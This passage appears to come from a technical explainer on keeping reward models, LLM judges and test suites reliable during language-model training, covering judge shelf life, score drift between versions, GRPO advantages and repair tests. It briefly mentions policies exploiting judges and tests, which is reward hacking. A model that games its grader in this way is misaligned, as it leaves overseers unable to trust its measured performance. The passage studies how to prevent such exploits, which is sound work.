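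In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models as judges by three methods, using solutions to hard mathematics problems written by either older, weaker models or newer, stronger ones. Training on the newer solutions improved the judges' accuracy on such solutions in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 percentage points. On the older solutions, six of the nine were less accurate than judges trained on those solutions, by up to 3.3 points. Training on the older solutions first and then on the newer ones gave a better balance. These judges graded fixed sets of answers, so the losses could be larger when a policy is trained against a judge and learns to produce answers the judge no longer grades correctly.

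Retraining also makes scores hard to compare over time, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If version two scores every answer three points lower than version one, a policy whose average reward goes from 5 under version one to 4 under version two has improved by two points. For this reason, Wolf and colleagues standardised the scores before comparing reward models. Developers can also score the same labelled answers with every version, which would reveal any corrections lost in retraining.

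GRPO removes a constant shift in reward by subtracting the group mean, but only if the same version of the reward model scores the whole group. If version one scored two of four equally good answers and version two scored the others, the scores might be 5, 5, 2 and 2. The normalized advantages would then be +1, +1, −1 and −1, although the policy should learn nothing from the group.

### Adding tests to a suite

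Adding a test to a suite is similar to retraining a reward model. The new test removes an exploit only if it runs the faulty program on an input where the program fails and the test's expected result is correct. Someone therefore has to find or anticipate the mistake first.

Forgetting is less of a problem with a test suite than with a reward model. If a program has to pass every test, adding a test can only turn a pass into a failure, so earlier corrections stay in force as long as nobody removes the tests that enforce them.

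But a bad test can reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models rejected the correct fix. Running each proposed test on the correct fix catches this error before training starts. In the same audit, an automated process that ran its proposed repairs in a container fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.
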